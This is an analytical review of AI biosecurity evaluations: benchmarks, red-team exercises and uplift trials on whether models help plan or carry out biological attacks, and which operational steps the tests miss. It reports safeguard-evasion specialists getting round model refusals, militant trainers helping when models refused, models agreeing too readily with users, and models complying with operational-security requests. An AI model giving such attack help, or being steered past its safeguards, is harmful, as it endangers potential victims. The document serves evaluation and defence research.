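The BioTIER score does not measure how useful an answer would have been. Three AI models vote only on whether a reply contains the substance of what the user asked for, so an accurate, detailed answer counts the same as a confident one that would ruin an experiment. If the model refuses, there is no answer to grade. Marshall and colleagues therefore describe the score as a measure of refusal policy and an upper limit on access to information, not a measure of uplift.

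SPIKE-Bench provides evidence that the difference between willingness and ability to help matters. Ten of its models refused no prompts, but the share of their replies that passed every check ranged from 0% to 24.4%, so some of them produced almost nothing plausible. Another model refused 42.3% of the prompts, yet 24.1% of its replies passed, nearly the same share as the best of the ten.

Across all 32 models, Quan and colleagues found almost no correlation between the refusal rate and the share of replies that passed (−0.05, where −1 would mean that more refusal always went with less predicted risk). But the five models that refused more than 90% of the prompts all had pass rates of 1.1% or less, so near-total refusal did keep plausible output from the user, at least for these prompts. Partial refusal indicated little about the remaining replies.

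### How refusals hide capability

When an agent refuses a test task, the evaluator has no product to inspect. If the agent is blocked halfway through, the evaluator also can't tell whether it could have completed the later steps. As with question-and-answer tests, evaluators can count the attempt as a failure or leave it out, and either choice can mislead.

Counting refusals as failures can change which model ranks first. On BioSecBench-Function, Opus 5 led with 50.3% when Wang and colleagues left out refusals. When they counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 42.3%, behind xAI's Grok 4.6, which had refused almost nothing and scored 44.1%.

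The same model can appear more capable with one harness than with another if its score leaves out the tasks it refused. On 13 tasks about how readily viruses spread, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100% with one harness and 58% with another. It refused more tasks with the first harness, including some that it attempted and failed with the second. When refusals counted as failures, the scores were 38% and 36%.

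In a more extreme case from DRYLAB-Bench, Claude Fable 5 refused 87 of its 90 assignments but averaged 0.754 on the other three, far above the pooled score. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model did not refuse because it lacked ability. That is plausible, but three assignments are too few to measure how capable it is. Counting each refusal as zero would lower its average to about 0.03, and one of the most cautious models would then appear to be among the least able.

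Outside evaluators may know least about the models that are likely to be the most capable, because advanced models often have strong safeguards and the riskiest tasks trigger them. Lee and colleagues expected Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to be among the most capable models they tested, but could not adequately test either on the viral-protein task. ABC-Bench likewise has no score for three newer models on its screening-related task.

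Reporting results under both counting rules, as Wang and colleagues do for BioSecBench-Function, at least shows the uncertainty. A developer can go further by testing a version without safeguards, as Anthropic did with Opus 5 on VCT. The RAND researchers could not switch off the safeguards on closed models because they had to use the developers' public services.

### Acting through tools is not operational help

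Terms used in agent testing can make these benchmarks sound broader than they are. Lee and colleagues call part of their test "tool operation", which means getting a biological program to run and produce a result. An agent can do that expertly without giving any operational help with an attack.

The agents in these tests all do biological work. They design DNA, program a laboratory robot, choose and run protein software, or interpret experiments. ABC-Bench's screening-related task is the closest to an exception because it concerns a security check, but the agent still has to design DNA. Liu and colleagues recognise that the task omits most of the wider procedure around the check. They also list purchasing materials as a capability worth testing, but none of the three current tasks covers it.

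BioTIER's highest-risk set includes some operational knowledge related to biology, but the benchmark records only whether a model answers, not whether the advice would have helped. An agent's general skill at planning and correcting its mistakes might well carry over from using laboratory software to organising a group of people, but none of these benchmarks tests this.

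## What do controlled trials and planning exercises with people show?

A model's answer helps an attacker only if the attacker can recognise that it is correct and use it. Researchers have studied this step in trials where people plan an attack on paper, answer technical questions or work in a laboratory. These trials usually include a control group that has only the internet. The earliest trials used models from 2023, which are now several generations old, but one of these trials scored the organisation of an attack as well as its biology, unlike the benchmarks described so far.

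### Plans and answers on paper

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports on a RAND red-team exercise with AI models available in summer 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played groups planning a biological attack. Each team received one of four fictional scenarios, which set the group's aims, target population, location and resources. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had either of the models RAND calls LLM A and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

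Four biology experts scored each plan for biological feasibility, and four security experts scored it for operational feasibility. Both groups used a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The experts met for two days to discuss their disagreements before giving final scores.

Mouton and colleagues then combined the two scores into a viability score. They used the geometric mean, the square root of the scores' product, because an attack needs both the biology and the operations to work. In one scenario, a team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability was √(4.50 × 1.25), or 2.37. The internet-only team scored only 3.00 for operations but 4.25 for biology, so its viability was 3.57.

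| Average score, 1 to 9 | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 for viability, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which starts at 7. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of that summer could not usefully assist in planning a biological attack.

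The sample was too small to support much more than that. RAND estimated that the exercise could have detected a difference of about one point, and that it would have needed ten times as many teams to detect one of 0.22. The largest difference in favor of a model was in operations, where teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.14). Mouton and colleagues suspect this was due to chance, and the chat logs were not enough to determine whether the teams' advantage came from the model. The result is too imprecise to show operational uplift or rule it out.

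Safeguards also affected the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, mostly about biology but some about operations, and its users went back to searching the web. RAND did not test a model without safeguards, so the exercise may understate what the models could do.

The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to AI. RAND added three teams to one of the scenarios. Two had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. The third, made up of specialists in getting round model safeguards, lacked biological and operational experience but had the highest viability score, 5.24. Only four experts scored that plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attribute the plan's success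 mostly to careful reading of scientific papers and say the model contributed little.

RAND's exercise included operational planning, but each plan received only one operational score, so a plan with good logistics and poor concealment could score the same as the reverse. Mouton and colleagues suggest dividing the criteria more finely in future.

They also say that larger experiments will need more time and money. Even the original was too slow to repeat for every new model. Its twelve main teams were allowed up to 2,880 hours in total (12 teams × 3 people × 80 hours), and eight experts then had to read and discuss the plans. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, says developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release.

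OpenAI asked much less of each participant in its 2024 trial with GPT-4. The 100 biologists and students worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage from ideation to release, and spent 20 to 30 minutes on each. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, each about a different biological agent and process so that participants would not learn too much about any one of them. Experts marked the answers out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took on each task and asked them how difficult they found it.

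With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, and using the model saved no time. OpenAI notes that completeness may have risen partly because models tend to write long answers, while people using the internet don't always write down every detail they find.

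The biologists' larger gains do not establish that experts benefit more from AI, because OpenAI gave the biologists, but not the students, a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly. OpenAI's study found a mild uplift while RAND's found none, and the company thinks the research version, larger sample, shorter tasks and different scoring may help explain the difference.

OpenAI's separate tasks had correct answers, so marking them was more objective than scoring RAND's whole plans. But participants did not have to make the stages fit together. They could give a good answer about production without considering whether a group had the people, money and secrecy to carry it out.

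### Anthropic's acquisition-planning trials

Anthropic has run trials that fall between these two designs. Participants write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without one of the company's models, and graders mark the plan against a detailed list of steps. In the trial reported in the Claude Opus 4 system card of May 2025, the internet-only group averaged about 25% of the marks and the group with Opus 4 averaged about 63%, roughly 2.5 times as much. The average with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, was 42%.

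Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of five times or more would add significant risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out a need for stronger safeguards. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the acquisition result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3. The same paper criticises earlier uplift trials for using as few as eight to ten participants. RAND's experience suggests that a few able people could easily change the average in groups that small.

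A ratio of scores is also an awkward basis for a threshold. If the control group averages 25%, even a perfect plan scores only four times as much. If the five-times threshold refers to this ratio, no model could have reached it in the Opus 4 trial. The same AI-assisted plans would also have looked more alarming against a weaker control group.

Anthropic has since reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Those with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. This figure cannot be compared with the higher one for Opus 4 on acquisition planning, because the participants were more expert and the task was to write a scientific protocol.

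Red-team exercises on later models suggest that expertise matters. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) describes exercises that Google ran on Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.6, in which experts tried to get the models to help design, produce and release a biological threat. In general, the models sped up experts' research but confused novices. The models agreed too readily with the user, left out detail and showed poor strategic judgement. Strategic judgement matters for a whole plan because someone has to notice when a course of action is not worth pursuing.

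Anthropic has not published the plans or the full marking criteria, for security reasons. Acquiring a weapon presumably involves purchasing and concealment as well as science, but outsiders cannot tell how many marks each part was worth. A score of 63% could come from strong biology and weak operations, or the reverse. According to Transformer, Anthropic said when it released Opus 4.6 that it did not know how uplift in an evaluation translates to the real world, and that restrictions on information limited its understanding of likely attackers.

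### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

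Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used low-risk materials to produce a type of virus that cannot replicate by itself. Hong and colleagues gave them goals but no protocols, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the criteria for success.

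Hong and colleagues' preregistered main outcome was completion of three core tasks: keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, joining pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The table shows their result for the full core sequence and the single-task success rates from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
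|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence, so one or two people doing better or worse would have changed the result. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI being either a large handicap or a large advantage. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

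After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This analysis was post hoc, so it carries less weight than a planned test, but it uses much more of the data. The results suggest that the models of mid-2025 gave novices a modest benefit on average, or possibly none, and that a very large benefit under these conditions is unlikely.

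The AI group also made more partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of its members completed the step, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. They did worse only on the last step of DNA assembly.

The participants' conversations with the models suggest why. People could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but DNA assembly required the models to analyse sequences and recommend particular fragments and reagents, and they often got these wrong. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but were about as likely to request the correct ones.

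The success rates in the table fit this account. They imply that about 14 people with AI produced the virus, but only four of them also completed the other core tasks. In the internet group, about nine people produced it and five completed all the core tasks. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that some people got through one part of the sequence with AI's help and then got stuck on another.

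Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile, which is hard to convey in text. AI users could have sent the models photographs of their work, but 40% never uploaded an image.

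The main result surprised many specialists. Before it was known, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. A researcher who helped run the trial wrote in a METR post that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat in response. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. The same forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, so they did not expect attacks to increase in proportion to laboratory success.

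The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR notes that leading biology benchmarks cost a similar amount, with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. However, four new leading models appeared during the trial. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores imply for real users. That would work only for models whose developers can still tighten the safeguards after release, which excludes models published for anyone to download.

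### Novices at a computer

The results were very different in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means done entirely on a computer), a 2026 paper from Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions from several biology benchmarks over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did longer design and coding tasks, usually one each. They had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

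AI made the novices about three and a half times as accurate, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This is a large effect, but the paper also gives the improvement as "4.16×", which overstates the change in accuracy because it is an odds ratio. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%.

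On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, above the baseline of about 22% for expert virologists. On the Fragment Design task from ABC-Bench, novices' average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778 with AI. Experts still scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 32.5% compared to 25.3% for novices with AI.

AI made no clear difference on one of the eight benchmarks, a long virology design challenge on which the internet group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534. All participants had been given the paper the task was based on. The researchers suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, because nobody had to search for the key source. If so, some of the uplift on the other tests came from AI's speed at finding the right information rather than from better understanding of it.

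Models alone often did better than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5%, while novices with AI averaged 42.2%. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. This makes sense on a test where the model usually outperforms the user. In Active Site's laboratory, however, participants who trusted a model's choice of DNA fragments could have ordered the wrong materials.

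Both groups were overconfident. When participants said they were 100% sure, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. A wrong exam answer gets the same mark whether the person was hesitant or certain, but in a real project, people who are wrongly certain can waste weeks of work or start something they otherwise wouldn't.

The ten non-scientists answered most of the question-based tests, so the results depend on very few people. Some of them had experience of evaluating models or writing prompts. Some control participants may also have used AI outside the study platform, but that would have made the measured uplift smaller.

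Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The researchers take this as evidence that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. But the participants were answering benchmark questions that could have come from a student or a scientist, so the result is much weaker evidence about how a model would respond to someone who openly asked for help with an attack.

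### Why the results differ

Participants in the two trials published in 2026 used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models cannot explain the difference between the trials. Progress in models since 2023 probably explains part of the contrast with RAND's exercise, though RAND's teams also had to deal with models refusing their requests.

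The outcome measured matters more. On a computer-based test, the model can produce nearly everything the novice submits. In a laboratory, success depends on the novice's manual skill and observation as well as correct instructions. Hong and colleagues add that a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

Success also becomes rarer as more steps have to go right. A person with a 50% chance at each of three unrelated tasks has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of completing all three. If AI raised each chance to 60%, the overall chance would rise to 21.6%, so a gain of one fifth per task would become a gain of almost three quarters overall. Small uplifts could therefore compound into a serious one over a long project. This effect does not appear in Active Site's data, where the estimated uplift was 1.32 for the three core tasks together, slightly less than the 1.42 for a typical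 task. A single step where AI doesn't help can cancel the gains from other steps.

The effect of more time varied across the studies. On the computer-based tests, participants with AI improved on most benchmarks as they continued working, while the internet group's scores hardly changed. In the laboratory, the internet group had 156 hours, which was ample time to learn from videos and practice, and it did about as well as the AI group on the full sequence. RAND's teams had up to 80 hours per person, but those with LLM A fell back on web searches. LLM B answered more readily, but its answers took time to check.

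Some of the shortfall may be due to the users rather than the models. Active Site's participants had four hours of training in how to use AI. METR notes that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with the user's skill with AI, so it could understate what the same model would do for more practised users or with better tools built around it. But the heaviest AI users were no more likely than others to succeed at cell culture, so the kind of question people ask probably matters more than the number.

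None of the trials described here tested trained biologists using AI in a laboratory. Experts ask better questions and can spot more of a model's errors, and the company red-team exercises suggest that they get more from a model. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

### Obstacles and choices outside the trials

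Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, materials and safety officers, whereas an attacker would have to set up a laboratory unnoticed. This support was necessary for a safe and fair experiment, but it meant that the trial did not measure how well the models could arrange a secret supply of equipment. Hong and colleagues list the omission of acquisition and setup among the trial's limitations.

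The rules also prevented participants from working as a group. Active Site blocked email and messaging, and OpenAI lists testing individuals rather than groups as a limitation of its own trial. Among the exercises with fully public methods, only RAND's asked a team to combine the biology with an operation under limited resources. Its members only had to write the plan, without recruiting anyone, keeping a secret for months or buying anything. In Transformer, Jasper Götting of SecureBio calls the operational side of developing a bioweapon "a little less well understood" than the laboratory side.

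Participants in the trials did not decide whether to proceed with an attack, either. Active Site's volunteers agreed to attempt harmless laboratory tasks for an hourly wage, with a bonus for completing the study. RAND's researchers began with a scenario in which their group had already chosen a biological attack. One internet-only team disputed the premise of its scenario on the first page of its plan. A real group that reached the same view might have abandoned the attack, but RAND's experts could score the team only on the attack plan that followed. They gave it the lowest mark for biology of any internet-only team.

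## Which non-biological parts of an attack do the tests leave out?

A group planning a biological attack would need money, people and premises. It would also have to choose a target and keep the police from noticing. Most of the tests described so far cover little or none of this work, and Ackerman and colleagues argue that biology scores are therefore an incomplete guide to risk. Their argument, which they published in December 2025, has four steps:

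1. An attack requires work that is not biological, such as choosing a target and avoiding discovery.
2. This work and the biology affect each other, so a test should not treat them as unrelated.
3. AI models can help with the non-biological work.
4. Existing benchmarks do not test that help robustly.

Ackerman and colleagues argue in a single paragraph that an attack takes more than biology and that models can help with the non-biological parts. Few people would dispute the first claim. The second is more contentious, and they base it on experiments that they cannot describe.

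### How far organisation explains failure

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a paper on how smaller wars might add to the dangers of AI, states that knowledge of how to build a weapon "has rarely been the only limiting factor". According to the paper, AI appears to be lowering the knowledge barrier to catastrophic terrorism, but whether more attacks succeed will depend on whether the material and organisational barriers fall too.

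The size of the organisational barriers relative to the scientific ones is much harder to estimate. Several biosecurity specialists interviewed for The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* cited the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Transformer puts the death toll at 14 and estimates that the cult's original plan could have killed hundreds or even thousands. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the cult managed the chemistry but had not worked out where and how to release the sarin.

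This is weak evidence about biological weapons, because sarin is a chemical that nobody has to grow or keep alive. Delivery is also partly an engineering problem, so Aum's mistake was not purely organisational.

Aum also tried to make biological weapons, but caused no known deaths with them. That failure is more relevant here, but its scientific and organisational causes are hard to separate. A laboratory can fail because nobody in the group knows enough, or because the leaders chose a loyal member over a qualified one, rushed the work or let no outsider check it. Those organisational faults look like bad science. A model that answered every technical question correctly might not have helped such a group much, since somebody still had to ask the questions and act on the answers.

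*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is more confident, stating that groups like Aum "could achieve far more devastating results" with AI guidance on designing pathogens, sourcing materials and dispersing them. It supports this by citing models that beat experts on virology benchmarks. Those scores are some evidence about the biology but none about sourcing or dispersal. Hailey Wingo of the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre told Transformer that help with choosing where to strike could be a bigger near-term risk than help with designing a weapon. If she is right, virology scores are a poor measure of the bigger near-term risk.

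### Evidence that models help with operations

Because the experiments by Ackerman and colleagues are undisclosed, readers cannot tell whether the models' operational advice was useful or just long. RAND's 2024 planning exercise scored operations separately but was too small to be conclusive.

The most detailed public evidence about how a violent organisation uses AI comes from conventional warfare. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a study of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state for 17 years. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members from both main factions. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other models, and described asking for technical help with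 weapons and for advice on tactics, security and what had gone wrong in past attacks.

One former fighter recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 men and lost 60. He said AI helped the group learn that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense. This is operational help that has nothing to do with biology.

Former members also said that both factions had set up specialist AI units. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions up to commanders or the unit, whose members consulted the models and sent back advice. Foreign trainers linked to Islamic State supplied laptops and practical instruction, and helped when a model refused to answer. This is very different from a benchmark in which a model gets a question once and an evaluator marks one reply, because a trained unit can try several models, ask again and compare the answers with what its commanders know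 from experience.

Juelich told the news agency AFP that jihadists had long been able to learn from the internet and experienced commanders, according to its report in eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. She thought step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions were new.

The study does not measure uplift. Premium Times, which reviewed the 93-page report, notes in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* that the report contains no platform records or forensic evidence. Juelich acknowledges that she could not independently corroborate several claims. She also says the study documents the members' belief that AI made them more effective, but cannot determine whether it did. A commander who had just lost 60 men might have switched to smaller units without a chatbot's advice.

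The study contains even less about biology. Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but HSToday reports that the group's use of AI remained conventional. Boko Haram's commanders can judge advice about a raid because they have carried out many, but they would have no such experience to help them recognise bad advice from a model about growing bacteria. The interviews therefore make it likely that an organised group would seek operational help from AI, but they do not show whether that help would enable the group to carry out a biological attack.

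Terrorism researcher Graig Klein of Leiden University, quoted in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, calls AI a "force multiplier" that improves what groups can already do and is less likely to lead to new kinds of attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, also expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

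There is plenty of evidence that attackers ask AI for help. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, has counted more than 30 public cases in which people got practical help from AI with terrorism or other extremist or mass violence. It links these cases to more than 70 deaths, though the attacks might have succeeded without AI. Together, the cases and the interviews make it reasonable to accept that models can give operational help, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much difference that help makes.

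### What the published tests cover

Ackerman and colleagues claim only that existing benchmarks do not "appear" to address operations robustly. They describe WMDP and mention two other sets of tests, one of which includes no biological threats. They do not review the existing benchmarks one by one, and several of the benchmarks described in earlier sections came out after their paper.

The table below makes that comparison and adds the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), which they designed to close the gap. The ratings are the author's reading of published descriptions, and the tests' developers might rate some entries differently.

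For laboratory work, "covered" means that participants handled real materials, and "partly covered" means that the test was on paper or on a computer. In the other columns, "partly covered" means that a test includes only some of the work or does not score it separately. "Not covered" means that the published description does not include the work in the test, and "undisclosed" means that the description is too brief to tell.

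| Test | Biological knowledge | Laboratory work | Acquisition | Delivery | Target choice | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Covered | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| LAB-Bench and LABBench2 | Covered | Partly covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Covered | Partly covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
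| ABC-Bench | Covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAND planning exercise (2024) | Covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| OpenAI trial (2024) | Covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic acquisition-planning trials | Covered | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
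| Active Site laboratory trial | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| B3 | Covered | Partly covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The table omits the protein-design and data-interpretation tests because they are entirely biological, and BioTIER because it records only whether a model answers. It also omits the 2026 trial of novices at a computer because it reused questions from other benchmarks.

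ABC-Bench's screening-related task is listed under acquisition, but it could also count towards concealment. Anthropic's row is mostly undisclosed because the company has not published its full marking criteria. The B3 row shows the categories that its designers set out to cover, but the items in each category may not be good.

The columns for target choice and concealment have the fewest entries. Apart from B3, only RAND's exercise clearly touches on them, and it gave each plan a single operational score. Developers and governments may well test these areas in private, but the claim by Ackerman and colleagues holds up for the published tests, and benchmarks released since their paper have added little coverage.

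### The objection that operational help is generic

One could argue that these omissions are not a gap in biological testing, because advice on renting premises, recruiting people or communicating in secret is much the same whatever weapon a group has in mind. A model that gives such advice to someone planning a biological attack would presumably give it to a bomber too. On this view, evaluators should test for such advice once, in a general terrorism benchmark, and biological benchmarks should cover only biology.

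Ackerman and colleagues accept much of this objection. They removed questions about terrorism in general from their set and kept them for possible use in other benchmarks. Some of what they retained is still borderline. One published sample task, on understanding how authorities operate, is described in a note as "mostly generic". They also have a statistical reason to be cautious about general questions. If one general skill, such as drawing up a schedule, determines how well a model does on 20 items, the benchmark measures that skill 20 times and exaggerates any improvement in it.

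However, there is little general terrorism testing to cover the non-biological parts of an attack. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, reviewed developers' safety reports. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, and Anthropic's on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions it as a red-team scenario. Neither report defines the term, and Google's report on Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. Tech Against Terrorism says government reviews of new models concentrate on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary.

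Tech Against Terrorism has begun to build such a benchmark. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a pilot that collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. The organisation listed 152 ways terrorists could misuse AI, then tested 26 sub-categories of that list with single questions, without follow-up. To estimate uplift, it automatically ran equivalent web searches and compared the results with the models' responses.

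Around a third of the responses gave real help beyond the search results. The models refused about 80% of prompts on explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those on operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. *Guardrails Under Test* suggests that developers built safeguards for the questions they expected people to ask.

That contrast fits Ackerman and colleagues' argument, because it suggests that a model can be much less careful about the planning around weapons than about the weapons themselves. But compliance with a request for security advice is hard to interpret. Journalists and stalking victims also need to know how to communicate privately, so a developer might want a model to answer many such questions. RAND's 2026 strategy for layered defences addresses this difficulty by calling for systems that flag patterns of activities that look harmless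 individually. The pilot also included two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed, which raises the overall compliance rate somewhat.

The objection is right that generic questions belong outside biological benchmarks, but that does not mean anyone tests them elsewhere. *Guardrails Under Test* recommends that developers evaluate terrorism as a separate category and stop assuming that tests for cyber or biological risks will include it.

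### Choices that depend on the biology

Some operational questions cannot go into a general test because the right answer depends on the biological agent. Ackerman and colleagues give target choice and precautions against discovery as examples. Similarly, in legitimate work, a company distributing a vaccine that must stay frozen needs a different plan from one shipping bandages, and a general logistics exam would not show whether the planner knew that.

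This reply shows that some items belong in a biological benchmark, but not how many or how much they would add. A model that does well on both biology and general planning may also do well on questions that combine them. Its two separate scores would then predict its score on the combined questions, and writing those questions would take a lot of work and add little information. A model might instead plan competently and know the biology, yet fail to notice that one constrains the other. Evaluators could find out by giving the same models all three kinds of question and comparing the scores. Ackerman and colleagues do not report such a comparison in the paper that sets out their argument.

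A chatbot's purely technical answers about biology could also help to conceal a plot, even if nobody asks about concealment, and no test item would pick up this effect. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, describes two ways AI could raise the risk of bombings, by making plotters more skilled and by making them harder to detect. Plotters could become harder to detect because a model gives them good advice on avoiding detection, but also because they no longer need to contact other people for support. Each person they consult might become suspicious or inform the police.

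The same reasoning applies to biology, where an untrained group without AI would need to approach a scientist. An evaluator who marked the model's answer would record the technical help but miss the operational effect. Measuring that effect would require studying how people seek help with and without AI, which is closer to an uplift trial than to a benchmark.

### Why operational questions are hard to write

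Publishing details about operations is at least as hazardous as publishing details about biology. Ackerman and colleagues named all nine categories in their scheme, but withheld the details of weaponisation, delivery, attack enhancement and operational security. They also restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users, because it could be used to plan an attack. These precautions seem sensible, but they prevent most outsiders from checking coverage in the areas where other benchmarks have the least.

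WMDP reduces the hazard by testing knowledge of harmless material that is closely related to dangerous material. This works less well for operations, because the harmless material closest to attack planning is ordinary project management, and questions about that are generic.

Many operational questions also have no answer key. Virologists can usually agree on why an experiment failed, or run another to find out, but nobody can test which of two attack plans would escape notice. Historical cases are a biased sample, because plots that police discovered early are better documented than those they never noticed. Evaluators therefore have to rely on expert judgement, and RAND's experts needed two days of discussion to finalise their scores for a small number of plans.

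Steph Guerra of RAND told The Irish Times that "you can't test biology end to end", because no one can let a participant build a real weapon. Laboratory researchers can partly avoid this problem by using a safer substitute, as Active Site did when it had novices produce a virus that cannot replicate by itself. A comparable exercise for concealment would need people to play investigators as well as attackers, and its result would depend on the investigators' skill.

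Good operational advice often depends on place and time, because laws, suppliers and police practice differ between countries and change from year to year. Ackerman and colleagues asked their experts for tasks that would remain relevant for at least five years, which keeps scores comparable but favours general questions over current, local ones. A model that can search the web may help an attacker most with those current, local questions.

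Modern Ghana reports that when Nigerian forces began digging trenches around their bases to stop motorcycle attacks, Boko Haram fighters asked a chatbot how to overcome the trenches. The designer of a fixed benchmark could hardly have foreseen that question, and the answer would have been of little use to groups elsewhere. A red-team exercise could include such a local problem, but its results would be harder to compare between models.

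## Can a test capture how AI affects an adversary's decisions?

The tests described so far mostly cover attacks that someone has already decided to attempt. An AI model's answers might also influence whether a group attempts a biological attack at all, which broad option it prefers, such as a biological weapon over explosives, and whether it persists after a failure. These effects can occur separately. For example, bad advice could prolong a hopeless project that it played no part in starting.

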